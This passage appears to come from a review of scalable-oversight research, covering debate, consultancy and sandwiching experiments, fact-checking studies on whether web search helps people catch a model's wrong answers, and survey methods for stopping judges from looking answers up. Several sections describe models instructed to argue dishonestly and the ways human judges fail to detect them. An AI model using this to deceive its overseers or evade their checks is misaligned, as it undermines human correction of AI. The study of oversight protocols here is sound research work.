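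GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning could also have persuaded people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Persuasion would more easily explain a rise in confidence after reading the answer than a further rise after research. Access to evidence can help people resist persuasion. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), users often used evidence to identify convincing but misleading explanations.

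Finally, the web itself may have led people to the wrong answers. GPT-4 learned from the web, so the questions it got wrong may include many for which the easiest pages to find are incomplete or easy to misread. People could then have become more confident in the wrong option even if they researched both options fairly. The search-only group, which never saw GPT-4's answer, could be used to test this. If its members also moved towards the wrong option on those 12 questions, the model's influence cannot be the whole explanation. If they did not, the case for confirmation bias, or at least for some harmful effect of seeing the answer first, would be stronger. Neither version of the paper reports this comparison, and with ten people it could give only a rough indication.

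## Does searching help a judge notice that the model is wrong?

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, doing research made judges more confident even in the model's wrong answers. To expose an error by searching, a judge has to identify the claim the answer depends on, turn it into a good query, find a reliable page that contradicts the claim, and understand that page and trust it over the model. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the judge catches only about 41% of the errors. Experiments with programming questions, news stories and fact-checking show where these steps fail.

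### Judges who barely searched

In the two New York University pilots, most judges never wrote a good search query. Each question in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* showed a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of them invented by GPT-4. The first pilot used fairly easy functions and GPT-4 Turbo as the debater or consultant, and the second used harder functions and Claude 3 Opus. Five judges each took part in two debates and two consultancies per pilot.

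| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in debate | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy in consultancy | 100% | 90% |
| Searches per debate | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Searches per consultancy | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Pages visited per session | 0.95 | 0.7 |

Each accuracy figure comes from ten sessions, so a single verdict moves it by ten percentage points, and the pilots can't show whether debate or consultancy works better. The search counts are more informative. Judges opened about one page for every two searches, and several times they searched only for a variable name. Programmers make up variable names, so no website explains them. The judges did not know how these names differ from Python's own words and symbols, which any manual explains. They needed some knowledge of programming to know what to look up.

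Most of the judges' explanations the researchers quote are based on the arguments themselves. One judge worked through the computation by hand. Another distrusted a consultant who claimed that 14 is less than 5, and a third rejected one who defended a wrong output as a "metaphorical" reading of the code. Contradictions don't reliably show that an answer is wrong, though, because debaters with the correct answer often contradicted themselves too.

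A search could also have misled judges. Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which looks like a standard method for writing a number in another base but at one step subtracts the base instead of dividing by it. Given the number 8 and base 3, the function returns 222. The other option was 22, which is the correct way to write 8 in base 3. A judge who looked up how to do that conversion would have found accurate information and chosen 22, the wrong answer.

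The researchers had hoped that narrow, well-chosen searches would settle many disputes. For example, if one debater said that a Python symbol rounds a number down and the other said it rounds up, the judge could check the manual. A reader commenting on the write-up suggested that judges ask both debaters what to search for. That might have produced better queries, but it could also have let the debaters steer the judge towards their own evidence.

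The team dropped the project for a different reason. Consultancy was supposed to show that a dishonest model could fool these judges when nobody argued against it, but the judges got 19 of 20 consultancies right. GPT-4 Turbo argued vaguely. Claude 3 Opus refused to help, or switched to the correct answer, when its instructions hinted at deception. Harder questions led to fewer refusals but more mistakes by the models defending correct answers. The second pilot's confidence figures also imply that only two of its ten consultants argued for the wrong answer, so a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have scored 80%.

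The researchers concluded that the setting was not valid and that the result should not count against debate. The result is also weak evidence against search, since judges facing such poor liars had little need to look anything up.

### Queries that lead back to the false claim

People who are more willing to search can still end up believing a falsehood. Aslett and colleagues asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them only two or three days old, while professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Studies 1 and 5 compared people who were told to search with a separate group who were not. In the other three studies, the same people judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

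| | Design | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| Study 2 | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| Study 3 | Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Study 4 | Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Study 5 | Separate groups, searches recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching made people more willing to believe articles in general, though the increases for true articles in Studies 2 and 4 could be due to chance. If half the articles were false, and any verdict on those except "true" counted as correct, the net effect of searching on accuracy would range from a loss of 2.5 percentage points to a gain of about 2, which is very little help to an overseer who wants to catch errors.

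In Study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article called it true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their verdict to false. No group judged the articles twice without searching, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. But the studies that compared separate groups also suggest that searching made people more likely to believe false articles, and forming an opinion before going online clearly did not protect people from being misled.

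In Study 5, a browser plug-in recorded what Google returned, and the researchers rated the sites using scores from NewsGuard, which assesses the reliability of news sources. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only highly rated ones. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not choose who saw which results, but the way people searched may explain it. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers left out the original article.

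One false story used the distinctive phrase "engineered famine". 63% of searches that included that phrase returned an unreliable site, while no search that included "famine" without "engineered" in front of it did.

In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025), Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues reanalysed 765 of these queries. People who correctly identified a false article had made slightly more searches (1.8 on average, against 1.5), used fewer words from the headline and got results from somewhat more reliable sites. Perhaps better queries helped them, or perhaps people who were already suspicious searched differently.

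The same team then tried to teach people to search better. They gave 200 people a false article and a search engine, and showed most of them one of four tips, such as using their own words or reading all the search results before writing another query. No tip significantly improved the quality of the search results. Of the people told to read all the results, 78% identified the article as false, compared with 60% of those given no tip, but each group had only about 40 people and the researchers did not test whether this difference was significant. Most participants searched only once or twice, so a tip about follow-up queries had little chance to help.

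It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a model's mistakes. Low-quality news sites copy each other's stories, so a false article can often be found on several sites. When a model invents a legal rule, there may be no page that repeats it, and a search is more likely to find nothing than false support. Common misconceptions are a worse case, because the model may have learned them from the same pages the judge will find.

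### Claims that somebody has already checked

Searching worked much better in an experiment that Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki reported in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* (2021). They asked people in Japan whether Korean residents make up more than 20% of the country's welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7%. Half of the participants researched this claim for five to ten minutes, and the rest researched an unrelated one. Belief in the false claim was 37.9% among those who had not researched it and 25.6% among those who had.

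Searching helped most among people who disliked South Korea, although the researchers had expected confirmation bias to make it backfire for them. In this group, about 50% of those who had not researched the claim believed it, compared with 26% of those who had. Among people who felt warmly towards South Korea, belief was low whether or not they had researched the claim. About half of the people assigned to each condition did not finish, which weakens the comparison a little. The main experiment also tested only a false claim, so the results cannot show whether searching improved judgment or just made people more sceptical in general.

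*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a smaller result in the same direction. After 104 people searched online, their average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9, though the initial rating was already low.

The welfare claim is a single number that can be checked against government statistics, whereas a new news article makes many claims, and often no reliable source has written about any of them. Waiting does not necessarily fix this. In Study 3, Aslett and colleagues repeated their experiment with articles published three to six months earlier and found nearly the same effect. They point out that fact-checkers never check most false stories.

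When fact-checkers have already assessed a claim, a person who searches can find their verdict. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested 961 Americans in four groups on claims from fact-checking organisations. People who read unrelated news judged 59% of the claims correctly, and people who searched for themselves judged 73% correctly. The two groups that used the researchers' AI fact-checker scored about 84%. One version of the tool showed people the professional fact-checkers' classification, so part of that advantage came from software looking up the answer.

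Ten days later, the participants judged five new claims without any tool. The people who had searched were right 77% of the time, while the other three groups scored between 59% and 61%. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that searching builds skill and reading an AI system's verdict does not, but the evidence is weak. The researchers recruited the search group later than the others instead of assigning people at random, and only 46% of it returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. The search group also did better without tools than it had while searching, which makes it more likely that mainly the stronger participants returned.

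### Evidence without a verdict

A judge in an oversight experiment has usually read the model's answer before searching. Si and colleagues show how reading the model's answer affects people who are given the evidence instead of having to search for it. People who read ten Wikipedia paragraphs and people who read ChatGPT's explanation had almost the same average accuracy, but the two groups differ once the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

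| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, its explanation lowered people's accuracy to well below chance. The paragraphs did not mislead people in this way, but accuracy with them was only 54%, close to guessing. These claims were harder, and the software that picked the paragraphs had sometimes missed the evidence. Giving people explanations for both sides, much like a one-round debate, also removed the harm, but it made them less accurate where ChatGPT was right. Each condition had few people, so only the larger gaps in the table deserve much weight.

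Participants also wrote down their reasons. When people with only the explanation recognized that it was wrong, they had most often noticed that it contradicted itself, as the programming judges did. People who also had the paragraphs mostly relied on those, but did not always use them well. When these people went wrong despite a correct explanation, the most common cause was misreading the evidence (38%), followed by insufficient evidence (29%). One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the paragraphs and no mention of eleven, but still marked the claim as true.

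### When a fact-checking assistant is wrong

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger experiment in which raters could do their own searches. The raters judged sentences written by Google's Gemini model. A separate AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. In *Scalable Oversight*, an early talk on the project, Bridgers (2024) described it as a form of sandwiching and warned that a rise in average accuracy can hide a fall in accuracy on the cases where the assistant is wrong.

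The experiment supported this. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant was right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw from the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

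(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper also gives 69.3% as the overall score without assistance, but only 67.3% fits the split.)

The raters in the top row could search the web but never saw the assistant's output. They were right on 61.5% of the sentences that the assistant got wrong. Raters who had the same web access but also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right on only about 45%, despite an on-screen warning that the verdict might be incorrect. This comparison, which is missing from the study by Recchia and colleagues, shows that seeing a wrong answer can make people less accurate than searching alone.

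Showing people search results and quotations without a verdict avoided that harm. This improved their accuracy on the sentences that the assistant got right. On the sentences it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. So even the best version of the assistant did not clearly help people catch its mistakes.

The team also tried a simple debate, showing raters two outputs from the assistant that argued for opposite verdicts. Raters were no longer misled when the assistant was wrong, but they also did not benefit when it was right. Their overall score was 64.9%. The assistant had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest version, so they may have ignored the assistant. The result is therefore weak evidence about debate between capable models.

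In several other experiments, people did better on average with an AI system's help. In *CANDY* (2025), people judged Chinese claims with the search engine Baidu or with a version of GPT-4o that could retrieve web pages. Depending on their education, they scored between 69% and 86% with Baidu and between 77% and 88% with GPT-4o. The group that did worst with Baidu gained 12 points with GPT-4o, while the group that did best gained 2. People who search badly have the most to gain from a capable model, but they are also poorly equipped to notice when it is wrong. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that people changed their beliefs in response to a chatbot's fact-checks even when those were incorrect or inconclusive.

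### Time, pay and practice

Checking evidence is slow, so a judge under time pressure has a reason to accept the model's answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people spent about 2.5 minutes on a claim when they had paragraphs to read and 1 minute when they had only ChatGPT's explanation. Churina and colleagues interviewed eight people and found that many gave up on checking a claim by themselves within five minutes, out of frustration or fatigue.

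Spending more time does not reliably help judges notice that the model is wrong. Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between time spent and accuracy across all the conditions they tested. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw only a list of search results took longest and did no better than raters without help. But none of these experiments randomly gave some people more time than others, so the effect of time alone remains unknown. People may spend longest on the questions they find hardest, which would hide any benefit of the extra time.

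Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. Among raters without the assistant, this raised accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong from about 61% to 67%, a barely statistically significant difference. Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

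Practice made raters better at finding the truth themselves, and it helped them more than the assistant did. In a later test on the 280 hardest sentences, more experienced raters scored 74.1% without help. Those who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdict and stated confidence, scored significantly lower, at 70.0%.

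## What does an experiment measure when it forbids searching?

A ban on outside sources stops judges from looking up answers, but it also stops them from checking claims. Their scores still include answers they already knew.

### An early test with a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues wanted to find out whether sandwiching experiments were workable, so they used the simplest protocol they could think of, in which judges chatted with an AI assistant and then answered a question. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). RLHF had made it helpful but not reliable.

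The judges worked on four-option questions from one of two datasets. MMLU's questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY's questions are about stories and articles of around 5,000 words. Reading one of these texts properly takes 15 to 30 minutes, but judges had only five, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each task and kept the results of four. Each judge answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

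| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| Judges with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The model on its own did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and software picked the most promising attempt before the model answered. Judges with the assistant still scored about 10 points higher on both tasks, and they beat unaided judges by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The two sets of questions may have differed slightly in difficulty, but hardly by that much. Practice can't explain the gains either, because the judges worked with the assistant before working alone.

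The ban on web search applied to unaided judges, and the paper gives no such rule for judges who had the assistant. The story task instructions in its appendix encourage judges to use the assistant however they want and do not mention the web. Judges on the exam questions got a slightly different version, which the paper does not include.

The assisted judges probably did not search much. Bowman and colleagues write that these judges had "limited ability to fact-check the model", and in one transcript a judge asks the assistant what an easement is, a question a search engine would have answered just as well. But if some of them did search, part of the 18-point gain on MMLU came from the web, because the unaided judges could not search.

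### Two judges who did too well

The fifth judge on each task scored far above the others without any help. On MMLU, this judge got 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the fifth judge got 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Both high scores also beat the model's best result.

Bowman and colleagues excluded these two judges because a sandwiching experiment needs judges who lack something the model can supply. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the two, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

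Including the two outliers would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, so leaving them out makes the assistant look more useful. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion also makes it harder to observe cases in which the assistant doesn't help. Even with searching banned, the MMLU outlier's score of 84% could have come from secret searching or from already knowing the answers. In either case, the participant would have learned nothing from the model.

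### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Most judges know some of the answers, even if few know 84% of them. Prior knowledge affects a study the same way search does. By the earlier arithmetic, the judges would have got almost exactly the same score on MMLU if they had answered from memory when they could and deferred otherwise.

The judges described a more skilful approach, in which they asked the assistant for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, posed each option as a separate true-or-false question, and reset the conversation to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. If this questioning produced the gain, we might expect longer conversations to lead to better answers.

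Recchia and colleagues obtained the data and found the reverse. On MMLU, judges sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. Each additional message was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of a correct answer. Judges who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. In a second set of data from the same group, the difference was larger (3.6 messages versus 5.8).

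We would see this if judges answered quickly when they knew the answer, or when they simply accepted the assistant's. But we would also see it if cross-examination worked, because people ask more about hard questions and are more often wrong about them. Ruling this out would require knowing what each judge believed before talking to the assistant, which Bowman and colleagues did not record. The 399 answers in the first dataset also came from only four people, so one judge's habits could strongly affect the result.

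The scores of unaided judges offer some further support for the explanation. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy on MMLU rose from 57% to 66%, matching the model's best setting. So the judges knew different things, and their confidence was a useful guide to who was right. Their average confidence (54%) was also close to their accuracy, which suggests that they could tell what they knew and were well placed to defer on the rest.

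None of this applies easily to QuALITY. Judges sent the same number of messages (4.5) whether they were right or wrong, and the second dataset showed no clear difference either. Unaided judges could not have known facts about an unfamiliar story in advance, and combining their votes raised accuracy by only about one point. Recchia and colleagues accept that their explanation does not cover this task and suggest that people and the model may have contributed different skills.

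On QuALITY, unlike on MMLU, the judges also had the source on screen, and it was the most useful resource for checking claims. They could ask the assistant for a quotation and search the story to see whether it was real. The ban on outside resources did not prevent this.

Even so, deferring to the model could have produced much of the QuALITY result. If unaided judges found 32% of the answers in five minutes and guessed the rest, they would have scored 49%. If they had then accepted the model's direct answers instead of guessing, they would have scored 72%, which leaves 5 of the 28 points to explain. This assumes judges could tell when they had found the answer, which is doubtful, since their average confidence without the assistant was only 38%.

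### Questions that judges could not answer beforehand

In Study 1 of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tried to repeat the result with questions whose answers few judges would know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The assistant was GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

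Participants recorded how probable they thought each option was, questioned the assistant for as long as they liked, and then recorded their beliefs again. The instructions told them to avoid the open internet and to rely on "only what you already know and what the assistant can help you learn". The instructions also included the cross-examination techniques that Bowman's judges had recommended.

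Before talking to the assistant, participants were right 55% of the time, the score they would get by knowing one answer in ten and guessing the rest. Afterwards, they were right 71% of the time, which is a large improvement but significantly below the 75% they would have got by always agreeing with the model.

According to the published figures, participants rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers and avoided only 72 of its 192 wrong ones. They could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. A participant who started at 50% would on average have ended up about 82% confident in the model's answer when it was right and 69% when it was wrong. But as in the study with web access, they became more confident in both.

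Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant got the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong:

- In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both.
- In 20, the assistant argued for the correct answer this time, so there was no error to catch.
- In six, the participant learned nothing useful and presumably guessed.
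- In four, the participant seems to have entered the opposite answer to the one they intended.
- One participant already knew the answer, and one broke the rules by asking an outside source.

By this count, judges who could not search caught about one in five of the model's errors by questioning it.

Half of the participants also read the assistant's arguments for both options before the conversation started. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study did not show that the arguments improved accuracy overall. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations for both sides also helped when the model was wrong.

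Study 1 is consistent with the idea that prior knowledge produced the gain in the earlier experiment, because the pair's advantage over the model disappeared when judges knew little. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The model was right 75% of the time instead of 57%, which left less room for improvement. Even a judge who answered from memory whenever possible and otherwise deferred to the model would have reached only about 78%. Participants also answered four questions each instead of 100, so they had little time to learn the assistant's weaknesses.

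Comparing the 71% in this study with the 74% that judges with a browser scored in Study 2 cannot show how much searching contributed. The two studies used different models, questions and participants, and Study 2 paid people to spend far longer on each question.

### Recording what judges believe first

Recording judges' initial beliefs is much more useful when they cannot search, because any later rise in accuracy must come from the protocol or from judges reconsidering on their own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses this approach.

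The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In the pair on supersonic air travel, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights were not viable. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The researchers told judges not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or any other outside source.

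The study's 507 human judgments come from five experiments, some of which involved group discussion or a final question on a different subject. The comparison between ordinary debate and consultancy is based on only 172 people.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched to the right answer | 19 | 16 |
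| Switched to the wrong answer | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The debate judges finished 9 points ahead of the consultancy judges, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of this size. The judges' initial beliefs make the case for debate stronger. The debate judges started 10 points behind, and almost five times as many of them switched to the right answer as to the wrong one. In consultancy, the switches cancelled out. The consultancy judges also answered twice, so their result suggests that a second chance to answer does not by itself raise accuracy.

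The debate judges' low starting accuracy inflates their improvement somewhat, because when most people begin with the wrong answer, random changes of mind help on average. If the 23 debate judges who switched had been picked at random, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. It rose by 16, so most of the gain remains after accounting for this effect. The result is still only moderately strong (p = 0.028), and no outside experts checked the statements.

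The average gain also depends on what the judges believe at the start. The researchers first asked about the general topic, for example whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong about it. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among those who were wrong, and from 62% to 70% among those who were right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) found the opposite pattern on more familiar subjects. On claims about COVID-19, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, while sceptical judges gained about 5. Neither subgroup's gain in the newer study was statistically significant, so the two studies may not really disagree, but a study with a different mix of judges could easily find a different benefit from the same protocol.

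Recording judges' initial beliefs still does not control for background knowledge that helps them assess an argument. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other insisted that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can see at once who is lying, even after knowing nothing about American aviation policy and initially choosing the wrong statement. If that judge switches to the correct statement, the switch counts as a gain from debate, which is reasonable because the judge did evaluate the arguments. But the same judge might do no better than chance in a debate on a subject they remember nothing about.

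### What judges lose without the web

A judge who has never heard of Concorde is in a much worse position. The two debaters disagree about a historical fact, and nothing in the transcript settles it, although the judge could look it up in seconds with a browser.

Bowman and colleagues include a conversation that shows the same problem with a single assistant. The judge had to say which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. Using a technique that participants had found helpful, the judge put the options to the assistant as true-or-false statements in separate conversations. The assistant first said that democratic leadership had produced the most work and laissez-faire leadership the least. In a later conversation, it said that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective. The judge chose "democratic" despite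 this contradiction, but the correct answer was "authoritarian". The experiment is well known and easy to look up, so a judge with a browser might well have caught the mistake.

Without the web, judges depend heavily on contradictions of this kind, and participants in Study 1 caught most of their errors in a similar way. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken. An offline experiment may therefore reward a skill that works mainly on models that contradict themselves.

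Judges who cannot check claims may also trust the model too much. On MMLU, the assistant raised judges' average confidence from 54% to 80%, above their accuracy of 75%. On QuALITY, where judges could check the assistant's claims against the story, their confidence rose to 75%, just below their accuracy of 77%. The tasks differ in many other ways, so these results only weakly suggest that access to a source keeps confidence in line with accuracy.

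In the earlier algebra, a ban on searching sets findability to zero, so lookup no longer hides part of the protocol's gain. But the ban can also reduce that gain, because *p*, the accuracy of judges using the protocol, is now measured on people who have to take the model's facts on trust. This matters most for protocols that depend on evidence, such as debates in which each side must link to its sources. If judges cannot open the links, the researchers are testing a weaker protocol.

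If a protocol fails when judges can't search, the result is hard to interpret, because the protocol might have worked for judges who could check a few facts. A success is better evidence, because it shows that the protocol can help even when judges have nowhere to look things up, provided that they obeyed the ban and researchers have accounted for what they already knew.

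## Can a ban on outside help be enforced?

Oversight experiments provide little evidence of how many judges obey a ban on searching. Recchia and colleagues found one rule-breaker in the conversations they read from their offline study, but a search in another tab leaves no trace in a conversation. Survey researchers know more about the problem. They often ask people online how long a US senator's term lasts or who holds some political office, which anyone can look up in seconds.

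### How many people look up answers

Clifford and Jerit (2016), in *Cheating on Political Knowledge Questions in Online Surveys*, asked participants in ten studies whether they had got help from the internet or another person, and worded the question to make it easy to say yes. Where the researchers had done nothing to discourage searching, 24% to 41% of students admitted getting help, as did 13% to 14% of other adults and 4% to 7% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Clifford and Jerit attribute the low MTurk figure to workers being paid by the task, so they lose income while they search. An oversight study that pays a bonus for each correct answer gives judges a financial reason to search.

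Some people also lie about searching. *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* (DeBell, 2022) used catch questions, which are so obscure that DeBell assumed anyone who answered correctly had looked them up. One asked for the year of a little-known Supreme Court case, *Geer v. Connecticut*. In one survey, 75% of the people caught this way admitted searching when they had not been told to avoid it, compared with 56% when they had. A study that relies on confessions will therefore overestimate how well its ban worked.

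*Who's cheating on your survey?* (Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) used software on participants' devices to record the pages they visited, rather than relying on them to report their own cheating. In a German panel, 23% of people looked up at least one answer over four surveys. Few did so repeatedly, and no more than 12% looked up the answer to any single item.

A ban reduces searching but does not end it. *How Internet Search Undermines the Validity of Political Knowledge Measures* (Smith, Clifford and Jerit, 2020) reports two experiments with students. Among those asked to agree not to search, 20% and 22% searched anyway, compared with 69% and 72% of those told that searching was fine. In a national sample of adults told not to look anything up, 11% still found the answer to a catch question.

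### What searching did to the scores

In the first experiment by Smith and colleagues, students who were allowed to search averaged 4.8 correct answers out of 6, while those who had agreed not to averaged 3.6. Permission to search also changed what the scores measured. People who are interested in politics usually know more about it, and among students who had agreed not to search, a difference of one standard deviation in interest went with a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in score, compared with 0.13 among those who could search. The effort students had put into earlier parts of the survey hardly predicted their scores when searching was off limits (0.03), but it predicted them better than interest did when searching was allowed (0.36).

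If some judges search the web despite a ban, their scores could partly reflect how much effort they put into finding answers. A researcher studying what makes a good overseer might then identify the traits of a diligent searcher instead.

Munzert and colleagues are less worried, because marking every looked-up answer in their German data as wrong did not noticeably change how knowledge related to education, interest or other traits. The two findings are compatible, because few people in the German panel searched on any given item, whereas about 70% of the students with permission did. But a rate of searching that is harmless in a survey of hundreds can matter in an experiment with five judges. If one judge scores 85% by searching instead of 55% without it, the group's average rises by 6 points.

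### Requests, warnings and pledges

Researchers usually start by asking people not to search. The table shows what share of participants looked up answers with and without each measure. The first six rows come from Clifford and Jerit and the last three from DeBell.

| Measure | Participants | Without | With | How detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | Students | 24% | 18% | Confession |
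| Longer, sympathetic request | Students | 41% | 22% | Confession |
| Request and 30-second limit | Students | 41% | 16% | Confession |
| Request and pledge | Students | 41% | 10% | Confession |
| Request and 30-second limit | Adults | 14% | 8% | Confession |
| Request and pledge | Adults | 14% | 6% | Confession |
| Warning | Adults | 24% | 7% | Catch question |
| Warning and pledge | Adults | 24% | 8% | Catch question |
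| Warning, pledge and feedback | Adults | 24% | 3% | Catch question |

The short request had the weakest effect, and with only 84 students the difference could be due to chance. DeBell's warning explained that some questions were so hard that a correct answer would probably mean the respondent had looked it up. Across his surveys, instructions of this kind reduced lookups by about two-thirds. *How To Detect and Influence Looking Up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions*, by Gummer, Kunz and colleagues, confirms in a random sample of the German population that instructions reduce lookups.

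The evidence for a pledge is more mixed than Clifford and Jerit's figures suggest. A pledge may stop people from searching, or it may only make them ashamed to admit it, and confessions can't show which. When DeBell used catch questions, adding a pledge to the warning reduced the share of people caught from 5.6% to 1.9% on one question, but it didn't help on another and made no clear difference in a second survey. At least 95% of people made the promise when he asked, so agreement is a poor guide to who will keep it.

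Munzert and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of an American panel looked up answers after pledging not to. That is far below the German figure, but the researchers did not assign the pledge at random, and the two panels answered different questions. The software caught four Americans, none of whom confessed.

DeBell got the lowest rate by adding feedback, a message asking anyone who answered a catch question correctly to stop looking things up. An oversight study could copy all of this with almost no extra effort, but it wouldn't stop the small group who intend to search regardless of the instructions.

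### Time limits, pictures and catch questions

A **time limit** works only if searching takes longer than answering honestly. The typical student who admitted looking things up averaged 27 seconds per question, less than the 30 seconds allowed. Students with a time limit also scored slightly lower than those who had made a pledge, although more of them admitted searching. Clifford and Jerit suggest that the limit hindered honest students. A time limit would be even less useful in an oversight experiment, where a judge needs several minutes to read a debate and could spend some of them searching.

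**Pictures** make searching harder. When DeBell showed a photograph of an obscure politician instead of the name, correct answers fell from about 10% to about 1% or less in two surveys. An oversight experiment could display its arguments as images so that a judge couldn't copy the text. The judge could still type a key phrase into a search engine. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that some participants send screenshots to AI models that can read them.

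Catch questions detect searching but prevent it only by serving as a warning. They miss anyone who searches on other questions but not on the obscure catch question. In oversight experiments, a catch question has to ask for something like an exact year, because half of all honest guesses are right when there are only two options. A judge with a capable assistant could also get that year from the assistant without breaking any rule. Researchers would therefore have to ask catch questions where the overseen model is not available, or they would wrongly flag honest judges in the group with the assistant.

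### Watching the browser or the person

Web pages can detect when a participant switches to another tab or program, a method called **browser-focus tracking**. Höhne, Cornesse and colleagues used it in *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* (2020) and estimated that about 30% of respondents looked up answers. But people leave a survey for many reasons. In the German panel, 66% visited another site during at least one survey, and only about a third of them were looking for an answer. The others were mostly reading email, shopping, watching videos or using social media.

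Response times are no more reliable. Munzert and colleagues built a statistical model that combined response times with facts about the person and the question. It detected 60% of lookups, but 40% of the cases it flagged were not lookups.

Software that records the pages visited is much more accurate because it distinguishes searching for the answer from reading the news. Screen recording also shows what a judge read and when. Recchia and colleagues used it when they allowed searching. Some universities give remote exams in lockdown browsers, which block other programs and websites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) propose that recruitment platforms offer something similar. They recommend screen recording only as a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it.

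The easiest way around all of these measures is a second device. A judge can read the question on a laptop and search for it on a phone, and the software on the laptop will register at most a pause. Munzert and colleagues tracked every phone and computer that participants had registered, but could not detect a borrowed phone or help from a person in the same room.

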